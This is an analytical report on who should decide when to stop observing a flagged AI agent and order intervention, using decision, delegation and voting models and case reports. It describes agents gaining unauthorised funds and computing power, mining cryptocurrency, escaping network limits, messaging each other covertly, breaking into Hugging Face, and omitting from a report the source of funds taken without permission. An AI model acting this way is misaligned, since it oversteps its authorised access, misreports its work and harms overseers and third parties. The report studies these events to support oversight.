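# Who should have authority to end observation of a suspicious AI agent and order intervention

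## What is being decided, and who could decide it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools, accounts or services, with little human supervision. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and buy supplies. Unlike a chatbot that can only describe a payment, an agent with access to a payment account can make one. Sometimes an agent uses its access to gain control of outside assets, meaning money, cryptocurrency, accounts, rented computing or paid services that the organisation running it did not authorise. Once somebody notices these assets, somebody has to decide whether to keep watching the agent to learn what it is doing or step in to limit it.

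It is not settled who has the authority to make that choice. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines and software, concludes that several firms can each stop part of such a system, but no single actor, public or private, has the authority to stop all of it. Five candidates come up repeatedly. The first is the developer, the company that trained the model the agent runs on. The second is the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and gives it tasks and access. The third is a financial institution, meaning a bank, payment company, exchange or stablecoin issuer that the agent's assets pass through (a stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer ties its value to an ordinary currency, usually the dollar). The fourth is a regulator. The fifth is an independent body, meaning an evaluator, auditor or board that neither sells the agent nor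 answers to those who do.

The EU's AI Act calls the operator the "deployer". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes the Act's description of a deployer as using a system "under its authority". The Act's "provider" is the firm that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider may be the model's developer or a company that bought access to someone else's model and built a product around it.

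### How an agent comes to hold money

An agent consists of a model and a program that runs the model. When the agent is asked to pay an invoice, the model only produces a request in text. The program holds the credentials (passwords and digital keys) and carries out the request. Perez points out that the program is conventional software, so conventional measures, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, work whatever the model produces.

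Most agents that handle money do so because an operator gave them the means. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, uses "digital wallet" for everything from a cryptocurrency wallet to an account with a payment company or a borrowed card credential. It ranks agents by financial freedom, from level 0, where the agent only advises, to level 3, where it manages funds and no human approves individual transactions. New payment standards make the upper levels practical. Under one of them, x402, a web server answers an agent's request with a machine-readable price and payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request without human involvement.

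Cryptocurrency removes one more check, because whoever holds the key to a wallet controls the funds without having to give a bank their name. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could use this to fund itself. The agent sells a service online, receives payment into its own wallet, and spends the proceeds on model access and cloud servers from firms that accept cryptocurrency. The sums so far are small. The paper mentions one agent that, according to the man who built it, published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

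An agent can also start acquiring assets without being asked. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, cite researchers at Alibaba who discovered that an agent under development had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency. They explain this through what the alignment literature calls instrumental goals: money helps with nearly every task, so a system pursuing almost any objective may seek it. The problem has also reached the leading laboratories. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that a research model spent test tokens without permission.

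### Whether a wallet makes an agent independent

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish two kinds of autonomy. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on its own perception and learning, and "execution autonomy" if outsiders cannot easily tamper with it or shut it down. In their view, a wallet provides neither. It automates payments so that a human need not approve each one, but the people who run the servers can still switch the agent off. They list among their field's misconceptions the claim, often made by companies that sell wallets for agents, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous.

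Qu and colleagues argue that self-sustaining agents are a near-term possibility, but in their scheme an agent that can pay for itself is not yet independent. An agent reaches that first stage when its expected revenue at least equals its operating cost, including model access, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Even then, they write, shutting down the one machine it runs on can disable it, however much money it has. It becomes independent at the next stage, when it uses its money to start copies of itself elsewhere faster than anyone takes them down.

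Both sides accept that an agent on a single server can be shut off, but they disagree about how soon agents will buy themselves a second server. Qu and colleagues offer little evidence that this will happen soon. In the 2025 test of freelance work they cite, a leading agent completed 2.5% of projects, though the field is moving fast and current agents may do better. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI agents with cryptocurrency. For anyone deciding whether to intervene, what an agent has bought therefore matters more than how much money it has.

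### An invented example: the purchasing agent

The following case is fictional. A manufacturer uses a purchasing agent that compares suppliers, negotiates prices and places orders. The manufacturer is the operator, and another firm, the developer, supplies the model. An accountant checking supplier refunds finds an account with a payment company that nobody at the manufacturer opened or authorised. A search finds two more. The three accounts hold $40,000 in total: $25,000 with the payment company, $9,000 in a stablecoin and $6,000 in prepaid credit with a cloud provider. None of the accounts appears in the agent's weekly reports.

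When the accountant finds the first account, the accountant cannot distinguish between three explanations for the agent's behavior. The agent may have been innocently following its instructions to cut purchasing costs, pooling refunds so that it could pay suppliers early and collect discounts, and renting computing to run price forecasts. It may instead be building a reserve that would keep it running if the manufacturer cancelled it. Or an outsider may have hijacked it with instructions hidden in a supplier's message. Marino and Juels mention an agent called AIxbt that sent about $100,000 in cryptocurrency to an attacker after a command injection of this kind.

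### Flag, observation, intervention

The accountant's discovery is a flag, a signal that an agent's behaviour needs examination, but it does not establish wrongdoing. Software can also raise flags, sometimes before a violation happens. Perez describes agents that gradually cross a limit through small steps that look sensible, and cites a study in which a monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. An early flag leaves more time to act but provides less evidence.

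After an agent is flagged, it may be put under observation, which means it continues to run, wholly or partly, so that people can learn what it is doing. Escalation means that those who noticed the flag pass the decision to someone with more authority. Intervention is any step that limits the agent or its assets. These stages can overlap. For example, the manufacturer could cap the agent's spending on Monday and keep watching it until Friday. The decision is therefore often about how much to restrict and how much to leave running.

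The mildest intervention is a spending cap, which lets the agent go on working. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes caps alongside time limits, lists of approved recipients and thresholds above which a human must agree. It recommends placing such limits as close to the wallet as possible, where they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves. In the invented case, however, the manufacturer can cap the wallet it issued but not the three accounts it didn't set up.

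An account freeze reaches those, because the institution holding the money stops it from moving, whatever the agent attempts. Banks, payment companies, and exchanges that keep customers' keys can do this, and stablecoin issuers can often freeze their own tokens. Marino and Juels explain that when an agent holds the key to a wallet of other cryptocurrency, generally no one can freeze the account or reverse a payment. The payment company and the stablecoin issuer could lock $34,000 of the purchasing agent's $40,000. They could lock none of that $34,000 if the agent had already converted it into bitcoin in its own wallet.

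Revoking credentials goes further, since it cuts off the agent's access to email, ordering systems and bank portals as well as to funds. *SoK* (2026), a separate survey of attacks on agents in general, recommends revoking them when a compromise is suspected, along with blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queued tasks and saving a snapshot of the agent's environment. The agent's program may still retry or find another tool for the same job, and an operator can revoke only the credentials it knows about.

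Suspension is meant to stop all of the agent's work. Perez counts at least six places where someone could halt it: the model, the interfaces to outside tools, the server running the program, the servers running the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Each has drawbacks. If the developer stops the model from answering, instructions already sent may still go through. If the operator shuts down the program's server, the program can start again on another, and the purchasing agent might use its $6,000 of cloud credit to do this. Cutting the power can corrupt the logs that investigators need.

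Recovering assets is at the top of the ladder because it takes property away, which requires someone to have established who owns it. Banks can often reverse a mistaken transfer, but a blockchain payment is final unless the recipient sends the money back, and spent computing credit can't be recovered. Qu and colleagues propose that the law attach obligations directly to an agent's funds, including a power to freeze or seize them.

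The more severe interventions are also harder to reverse. The manufacturer can lift a mistaken cap in a minute, whereas a week's suspension leaves orders half placed and a production line short of parts. An intervention against an agent that was doing nothing harmful is a wrongful stop, and it harms people who also did nothing wrong.

### Four powers that people confuse

Being "in charge" of a suspicious agent could mean having any of four separate powers: to raise a flag, to prolong observation, to end observation, or to carry out the intervention. In the invented case, the accountant can raise a flag. The payment company has part of the power to intervene, because only its staff can freeze the account there. It is less clear who can prolong or end observation. Suppose the head of purchasing, whose savings target depends on the agent, asks for another week to investigate. If nobody has the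 job of refusing, observation continues by default, and the head of purchasing has in effect prolonged it without any formal power to do so.

Older industries have had to separate these powers. Perez recounts that after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The worker who smells gas is often not the person entitled to close the unit, and the rule gives each a defined role. With AI agents, the powers are divided between companies as well as between colleagues. Perez describes a mismatch in which the actor with legal authority to halt a system may lack the technical means, the one best placed to see the danger may have neither the authority nor the means, and whoever profits from the system may not want to interrupt it.

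A "kill switch" therefore provides only the means to exercise the fourth power and does not settle the third. A stop order is a binding instruction to limit or suspend an agent, issued by someone with legal authority to do so. It formally ends observation, but someone with access to the servers or accounts still has to carry it out.

### What watching gains and what it risks

Continued observation can expose a false alarm. A few days of payment records, for example, might show the purchasing agent passing every refund on to suppliers at a discount. Observation can also reveal the agent's purpose, which a single account balance would not show, and lead to further accounts or copies. If the manufacturer suspends the agent on the first day, it may never learn of a fourth account, or of a second instance already running on the rented server. A later investigation would also rely on the records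 gathered during observation, such as logs, conversation history and saved memory.

But waiting can also do harm, and the harm grows with every irreversible payment. During observation, the agent may move money beyond the reach of a freeze, harm unsuspecting suppliers or customers, or start copies of itself. The information gained may also be worth less than it seems if observers rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that an OpenAI research model spent test tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use and left the source of the funds out of its final report, and that the company found out three months later. Observation that draws on bank records or network logs is less vulnerable to this problem.

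### The five candidates compared

No candidate for this authority has a complete view of the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the central gap. The firm hosting a model sees each call to the model and the customer account behind it, but not the agent's tools or its dealings with the outside world. An outside authority sees the agent's conduct, but not the calls or the account. The paper proposes joining the two views by having the authority place distinctive text where the agent will read it and having the host search its logs for that text within a narrow window of time. This identifies a customer account but does not reveal what the agent intends.

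The means of stopping an agent are just as divided among different parties. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for research on AI security, makes operators responsible for disabling applications and containing compromised connections to other systems. Companies that supply models can revoke access or restrict what an agent may do. The last column of the table is inferred from each party's position, not measured.

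| Candidate | What it can see | What it can stop | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Calls to its model and the customer account behind them; usually not the agent's tools or bank accounts | The model's answers, and the customer's access to the model | Earns fees while the agent runs; risks its reputation if the agent does harm, and customers if it cuts them off wrongly |
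| Operator | The agent's tasks, logs and authorised accounts; outside assets only if it looks for them | The agent's program, its tools and the credentials the operator issued | Benefits from the agent's work; bears the disruption of a stop and possibly liability for harm |
| Financial institution | Payments and account details on its own books; little of the agent's purpose | Transfers and accounts under its control, but not the agent itself | Earns fees from activity; risks penalties for passing illicit money and complaints over wrongful freezes |
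| Regulator | What firms report or must hand over, and the agent's public conduct | Little directly; it must order others to act | Has no sales at stake; faces blame both for missed harm and for halting lawful business |
| Independent body | Whatever records and systems others open to it | Nothing, unless a law or contract gives it that power | Has no sales at stake; depends on others for access and funding, and bears little of the cost of a wrongful stop |

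In the purchasing-agent case, the manufacturer has the fullest view and the most controls, and its production line stops if the agent does. The payment company could lock $25,000 without knowing that an AI system had opened the account.

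## Theory: when to stop watching, and how interests and delay move that point

Watching a flagged agent is worthwhile only while the evidence is worth more than the harm the agent may do in the meantime. A simple rule expresses this one day at a time. A decider who follows their own interests will watch for one more day only if

V + B > s · p · H

V is the value of the day's evidence, B is the decider's private gain from letting the agent run, and p is the probability that the agent is harmful. H is the harm a harmful agent does per day, and s is the share of that harm that falls on the decider. Rearranging the rule shows that the decider intervenes when p reaches the stopping point, (V + B) / (s · H).

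The figures for the purchasing agent are illustrative, like the case itself. Suppose a day of its records is worth $6,000, with $4,000 from the chance that they clear the agent and spare the manufacturer a needless stoppage, and $2,000 from the chance that they lead to a fourth account. If the agent is harmful, it does $50,000 of damage a day. This is more than the three accounts hold, because a hijacked agent could also place fraudulent orders on the manufacturer's credit. Someone who bears all of the harm and has no private gain stops watching when the probability that the agent is harmful, p, reaches 6,000 / 50,000 = 0.12, even though the agent is probably innocent at that point.

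### How interests move the stopping point

Few decision-makers bear all of the harm. If the agent cheats suppliers or spends other people's money, the manufacturer may pay only 30% of the damage. It then weighs the same $6,000 of evidence against $15,000 of harm and waits until p reaches 0.40. If the agent also haggles $4,000 a day off suppliers' prices, the manufacturer's stopping point rises to 0.67. The saving gives no one else a reason to keep the agent running, because the suppliers lose what the manufacturer gains.

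A regulator may err in the opposite direction. If the public blames the regulator for all the harm, and the manufacturer bears the cost of a needless stoppage, the regulator may count only the $2,000 chance of finding another account as a benefit of watching. It then stops at 0.04, a level of suspicion at which 24 out of 25 agents are harmless.

| Decider | Value placed on a day's evidence | Private gain per day | Share of harm borne | Stops at p = |
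|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears all the harm | $6,000 | $0 | 100% | 0.12 |
| Manufacturer | $6,000 | $0 | 30% | 0.40 |
| Manufacturer that also gains from the agent | $6,000 | $4,000 | 30% | 0.67 |
| Regulator blamed for all the harm | $2,000 | $0 | 100% | 0.04 |

These deciders could all be honest and agree on every fact, including p, and still stop at different times. In practice, a decider's interests may also bias their estimate of p, but finding that out requires experiments rather than arithmetic.

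Observers usually learn more from the first day's records than from the tenth day's, and H grows if the agent starts copies of itself. Both changes lower the stopping point as time passes, so an initial decision to watch doesn't justify watching several days later. Evidence is also worth less when p is close to 0 or 1, because it is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

One weakness of the rule is that it accounts for only the next day. If a suspicious payment takes three days to clear and its recipient can't be identified until then, each of the first two days of watching seems worthless by itself, although all three together may be worth the risk. Researchers handle a similar problem in clinical trials by setting statistical stopping rules before the trial starts.

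### What a referral costs

Passing the decision to someone neutral takes time, and the agent may keep running during the referral. At p = 0.2, each day it runs costs 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000 in expected harm, so a two-day referral costs $20,000. The records from those two days are worth $12,000 if somebody collects and uses them, which reduces the net cost to $8,000.

Whether a neutral but slower decider is worth the delay depends on what the interested party would have done instead. At p = 0.2, a neutral decider would stop watching, but the manufacturer, which bears 30% of the harm, would continue. If the manufacturer would watch for ten more days at a net loss of $4,000 a day, the total loss would be $40,000. A referral that ends observation after two days saves $32,000 of that. If the manufacturer would have watched for only one more day, the referral adds a day of observation and costs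 an extra $4,000.

At p = 0.5, the same manufacturer would stop the agent today on its own, so a referral would only delay a decision everyone agrees on, at a net cost of $38,000. Below p = 0.12, the manufacturer and a neutral decider would both keep watching, so a referral again gains nothing. A neutral decider therefore helps only when the two disagree, here between p = 0.12 and p = 0.40, and only if the referral takes less time than the manufacturer would otherwise have waited. This favours letting the operator stop the agent at any time without permission but requiring it to refer a decision to keep watching.

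A partial restriction makes referral cheaper. If a spending cap and a freeze on the payment account cut the possible harm from $50,000 to $10,000 a day, a two-day referral at p = 0.2 has an expected cost of $4,000. A neutral decider could then reasonably watch until p reached 0.60, provided the agent's behaviour remained as informative under the restriction. It may not, because an agent with less money to move may reveal less about what it would do with more.

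### An informed decider or a neutral one

The arithmetic so far assumes that the neutral decider knows as much as the operator. Usually it knows less, a problem economists have studied inside firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. The superior may overrule the subordinate, but a superior who has learned nothing does better by approving the subordinate's proposal than by guessing, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

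Let E be the chance that the superior learns the facts and e the chance that the subordinate does. The subordinate's choice prevails when the subordinate is informed and the superior is not, which happens with probability (1 − E) · e. For example, suppose a regulator has the final word on every flagged agent but learns the facts in 20% of cases, while the operator learns them in 90%. The operator's recommendation then settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases.

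The same model gives the value of keeping formal authority. Let W be the superior's gain from her preferred choice and α the fraction of W that she receives, on average, from the subordinate's preferred choice. Before deducting the cost of investigation, she expects E·W + (1 − E)·e·α·W if she keeps authority and e·α·W + (1 − e)·E·W if she gives it away. The difference is E · e · (1 − α) · W, so formal authority matters only when both sides are informed and disagree. With the figures above and α = 0.6, it is worth about 7% of W. A regulator therefore gains little from a legal power to stop agents if it has no access to their records.

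Aghion and Tirole, however, describe an advantage of delegation. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate, because the findings will determine the outcome. A subordinate who expects to be overruled may also keep quiet. In their model, the subordinate would get some fraction of the benefit of their own preferred choice if the superior's were adopted instead, and volunteers early information only if that fraction is larger than the subordinate's chance of learning the facts. An operator with a 90% chance of learning the facts would therefore volunteer early information only if the regulator's preferred choice gave it more than 90% of the benefit of getting its own way. By this logic, giving a regulator the power to stop agents could reduce what operators tell it.

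This conclusion may not carry over fully to suspicious agents. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, and closer checking improves behaviour. An operator that hides an unauthorised account resembles the embezzler, but one deciding whether an ambiguous account deserves a week's investigation is more like the subordinate in their model.

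Urgency also shifts real authority to the better-informed party. When the superior investigates only after receiving a proposal, and every day of checking costs money, the model predicts a shorter investigation and more automatic approval the sooner the opportunity expires. Nothing happens in that model until the superior approves, but a flagged agent is already running, so an operator that wants to continue gets its way during the delay as well as after a hurried approval. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate whose interests differ from the superior's might delay a proposal to leave less time for checking, and that a late proposal therefore deserves more scrutiny. They did not work this out formally, but extra scrutiny is also sensible when an operator reports a flag late.

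Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a superior does better by delegating to the informed party than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. He also found that the superior should sometimes delegate to an intermediary, and that keeping a veto usually hurts the superior unless the conflict is extreme.

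Delegation can lose its advantage over asking for advice when a decision has only two options. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies a superior who must accept or reject a project and consults an adviser biased towards acceptance. Accepting corresponds to continuing to watch, and rejecting to stopping. If the superior has no information of her own and the bias is small, she always follows the advice, so asking for advice and delegating produce the same outcome. Less detail can be lost in advice on a yes-or-no decision than on a choice of degree, such as how much to invest, where a biased adviser's advice becomes vague. That loss of information is why delegation does better in Dessein's setting.

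Suppose harmful and harmless agents are equally common, and continuing with a harmful one loses three times what continuing with a harmless one gains. Evidence runs from 0, which points strongly to harm, to 1, which points strongly to innocence. In the simplest version of the model by Garfagnini and colleagues, a superior who could see the evidence would continue only above 0.75. An adviser who privately gains an extra amount from a harmless agent, equal to twice the shared gain, recommends continuing above 0.5. The superior still accepts this advice, because the cases above 0.5 are on average just good enough to justify continuing. If the adviser's private gain is any larger, the superior ignores the advice and stops every agent, so a heavily biased operator can cause the wrongful stops it fears.

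If the superior has some information of her own, she does better to hear the adviser's recommendation and then decide than to delegate the decision or hold a vote in which both must agree to continue. In such a vote, the adviser can support continuing on weaker evidence because the superior must also agree. A neutral body that reviews an operator's request for more time should therefore treat the operator's view as advice and obtain some evidence independently.

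All of these models assume that one party is well informed, which may be optimistic for AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the same economic theory to the relationship between an AI agent and its user, where the agent has the information and the user has the formal authority. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on systems that make decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and scale. If so, the operator is also poorly informed about the agent it supervises, and a regulator that defers to the operator's knowledge may in effect be deferring to the agent.

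Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, an arrangement between full delegation and prior approval. The subordinate acts without permission, and the superior can reverse the action afterwards. Reversal is burdensome, so she intervenes only when the stakes justify it. In the purchasing agent's case, the payment company could freeze the account at once, and a neutral reviewer could lift the freeze the next day.

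### Voting among independent watchers

Another way to limit one decider's bias or ignorance is to involve several. Suppose, again for illustration, that three watchers examine each flagged agent. Each votes to stop 80% of harmful agents and, by mistake, 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyse such groups with the binomial formula. If each of n watchers votes to stop with probability q, and stopping requires at least k votes, the probability of a stop is the sum, from j = k to n, of

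C(n, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j watchers out of n. For two votes out of three, the chance of stopping a harmful agent is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896. The last two columns of the table apply each rule to 1,000 flagged agents, of which 200 are harmful.

| Votes needed to stop | Chance of stopping a harmful agent | Chance of stopping a harmless agent | Harmful agents stopped, out of 200 | Harmless agents stopped, out of 800 |
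|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.2% | 14.3% | 198 | 114 |
| Majority (two) | 89.6% | 0.7% | 179 | 6 |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% | 102 | 0 |

Letting any one of the three watchers stop an agent, instead of requiring a majority, catches 19 more harmful agents but wrongly stops 108 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile only if missing a harmful agent is more than about 5.6 times as bad as wrongly stopping a harmless one. Requiring all three votes is better than a majority only if a wrongful stop is more than about 13 times as bad as a missed harmful agent. A majority does best for most plausible weightings between these extremes.

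The balance also depends on how common harmful agents are. If only 5% of flagged agents are harmful, a missed one must do about 27 times as much harm as a wrongful stop before the any-one rule beats a majority. Sah and Stiglitz prove the general result for investment projects, showing that a committee should require more approvals when the pool of projects is worse. Stopping an agent is like approving a project, and few stops are worth making when most flagged agents are harmless. If a monitor raises many false flags, more agreement should therefore be required before anyone acts on its flags.

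It also matters whether the watchers work at the same time or in turn. In a committee, all three examine the agent at the same time. In a hierarchy, a case reaches the next level only if the level below has voted to stop, so all three must agree. In a polyarchy, which is decentralised, the watchers also work in turn, but the first vote to stop is final. Sah and Stiglitz observe that committees are the fastest and hierarchies the slowest, which matters when delay is harmful.

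If each examination takes a day, a harmful agent has done $50,000 of damage by the time a committee stops it, compared with $150,000 for a hierarchy and an average of about $61,000 for a polyarchy. The committee is faster but uses more labour, because all three watchers examine every agent. A hierarchy clears most harmless agents after a single examination, but it misses almost half of the harmful ones.

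Sah and Stiglitz assume that the watchers want the same thing and differ only in judgement. If so, watchers who are right more often than not about both kinds of agent have no reason to vote strategically under any voting rule. If their interests differ, the voting rule also determines whose interests prevail. Suppose the members of a panel agree on p, but the regulator would stop the agent at 0.04, a neutral body at 0.12 and the manufacturer at 0.67. The regulator's threshold applies if any one member may stop the agent, the neutral body's if a majority must agree, and the manufacturer's if all must agree.

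Adding watchers may also make each one less careful. Aghion and Tirole show that when several superiors share the benefit of checking, each may leave the work to the others. Three watchers who each expect the other two to read the logs may each fall short of the 80% detection rate they would achieve alone.

### When anyone can stop the agent alone

For most flagged agents today, the operator, the developer and the payment company can each act alone within their own domain, without a panel vote. This resembles the any-one rule. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses what happens when each member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Under the "unilateralist's curse", the group acts too often even if all its members want only the common good, because the member with the most optimistic estimate of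 the action's value decides.

In this model, each person sees the true value of the action plus a random error. If a harmful action's value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person mistakes it for beneficial about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%. By the same calculation, if five parties each had the watchers' 5% error rate and could each stop an agent alone, they would wrongly stop about 23% of harmless agents.

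The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's cooperation and any one member can block it. If the purchasing agent had used its cloud credit to start a copy elsewhere, the manufacturer and the cloud provider would both have had to act to stop it completely, so the more hesitant of the two would have determined whether that happened. An agent's spread across several hosts therefore changes the problem from too many stops to too few.

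Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their evidence where they can. Where they can't, each should consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour of acting, and demand a stronger case. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations for each of two people and 1 for each of four. The payment company's staff could reason the same way before freezing the account, if they know that the operator and developer have seen the same flag and done nothing. That inaction is weaker evidence against a freeze if the operator and developer have something to gain from waiting.

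Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse causes much trouble where institutions already check individual mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the danger. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical forum essay, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle of deferring to the group.

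The objection is persuasive for mild interventions. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is weaker when others can undo the action, although reversals waste effort and can lead to a tug-of-war. An operator might, for example, keep restarting an agent that its developer keeps cutting off. A one-day freeze with a prompt review resembles the early stage of drug testing, because a later check can catch a mistake, so a single party can reasonably impose it. Deleting an agent's records or seizing its funds allows no such later check, and so requires wider agreement.

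### When watchers make the same mistakes

The case for voting depends heavily on voters making independent errors. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for majorities, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each member is right more often than not and their errors are uncorrelated. But the errors of those watching an AI agent can easily be correlated. An agent that leaves an account out of its weekly report misleads everyone who relies on the report, and three monitoring programs built on the same model may all miss the same things.

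In the illustrative table below, the three watchers either judge independently or all see the same evidence and vote identically. Each cell gives the chance of stopping a harmful agent, followed by the chance of stopping a harmless one.

| Votes needed to stop | Always independent | Identical half the time | Always identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.2%, 14.3% | 89.6%, 9.6% | 80%, 5% |
| Majority (two) | 89.6%, 0.7% | 84.8%, 2.9% | 80%, 5% |
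| All three | 51.2%, 0.01% | 65.6%, 2.5% | 80%, 5% |

When the watchers always vote identically, the voting rule makes no difference and three watchers are no better than one. When they do so half the time, a majority wrongly stops about four times as many harmless agents as it would with independent watchers. Requiring unanimity no longer almost always prevents wrongful stops, and if any one watcher can stop the agent, the watchers miss about one harmful agent in ten instead of one in 125. A second watcher with access to the payment company's records can therefore add more protection than several extra reviewers of the agent's own reports.

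## Case reports: who noticed, who stopped the agent and who was told

The stopping rule depends on someone noticing the agent and deciding whether to let it run. In most of the cases that companies made public in 2025 and 2026, nobody was making that decision. When an agent keeps running for weeks after doing something it shouldn't, the reason may be late detection, where nobody able to act knows what it is doing, or deliberate observation, where somebody knows and lets it continue. Late disclosure is a separate failing, in which somebody knows and hasn't told the people affected. Better monitoring speeds up detection, but it doesn't help when a company already knows and lets the agent continue or doesn't tell the people affected.

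In nearly all of these cases, the developer was training or testing its own agent, so it was also the operator. It later wrote the main account of what happened. This section can't include incidents that nobody noticed, or that a company noticed but never published, so the delays probably understate how long such agents usually run.

### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

The case that comes closest to involving outside assets is the one at Alibaba that Marino and Juels cite. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company was training a model called ROME to carry out software tasks. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and is rewarded when it succeeds. During training, the agent began using the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks required this.

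According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, the alarm came from outside the team, from a firewall managed by Alibaba Cloud, which supplied the servers. Early one morning, the firewall flagged a burst of security violations, including attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team met urgently but took the alerts for an ordinary security incident, caused by a badly configured control or an intruder. The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. Eventually the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In one instance, the agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine, which could have weakened the team's control over it.

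The firewall detected the traffic but could not identify the agent as its cause. The team needed its training records, which had raised no alarm, to make that connection. The agent kept running in the meantime because the team was looking for a faulty setting or an intruder, so this was late detection rather than deliberate observation. *Let It Flow* dates neither the first alert nor the end of the mining, so the length of the delay is unclear.

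Once the team understood the cause, it had a strong reason to act, because the mining was using the team's processors and raising its costs. Most of the harm fell on the party in control, so s in the stopping rule was close to 1. Alibaba Cloud belongs to the same corporate group as the team's parent company, so the case doesn't show whether an unrelated cloud provider would have passed on the warning as readily. The public learned of the mining from a passage about training data in the report, dated December 2025.

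### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, in an environment that should have had no open connection to the internet. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release played the leading role, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

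| Date (2026) | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced an alert to agents in a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Took a compromised server offline after it failed, then rebuilt it with new restrictions |
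| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | The agents | Reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | The agents | Broke into Hugging Face, which detected and contained the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Received an alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
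| 20 July | OpenAI | Connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI | Stopped all training and use of the research model |

The advice of 27 June bears most directly on who should decide. The day before, agents had gained administrator access to an internal server. A monitoring tool detected unusual activity on the research network, and the responders linked it to one test. They also found that the agents were messaging each other and using the server to get around their network limits. The responders could have had the test stopped, but the on-call staff advised that this was not required, and 14 days later the agents broke into Hugging Face.

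This case comes closest to deliberate observation, but observation is worth its risk only if somebody studies the evidence. OpenAI took that risk by letting the agents continue and learned little from it, and there is little sign that anybody studied the evidence. Heavy activity continued for a week, until the server failed late on 4 July, and the responders returned only after that failure and a new alert. OpenAI's account of 27 June records the advice but gives no reason for it, so we can't tell whether a wish to finish the test played any part.

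Some employees detected the problem, but escalation failed. An internal team saw agents using a message board in late May, and the on-call staff saw it again in June. Yet OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

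OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after responders had removed shared login details and blocked the weak points they had found. These restrictions failed almost at once. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and the next day they exploited a weakness that OpenAI had not known about. Partial restrictions can in theory reduce the risk of further observation, but an estimate of how much harm they prevent has to allow for an agent that looks for another way round them.

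The agents then moved faster than most forms of review could have. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private collections of source code. A neutral decider who needed two days to handle a referral would have acted after most of the damage was done.

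### How OpenAI found out

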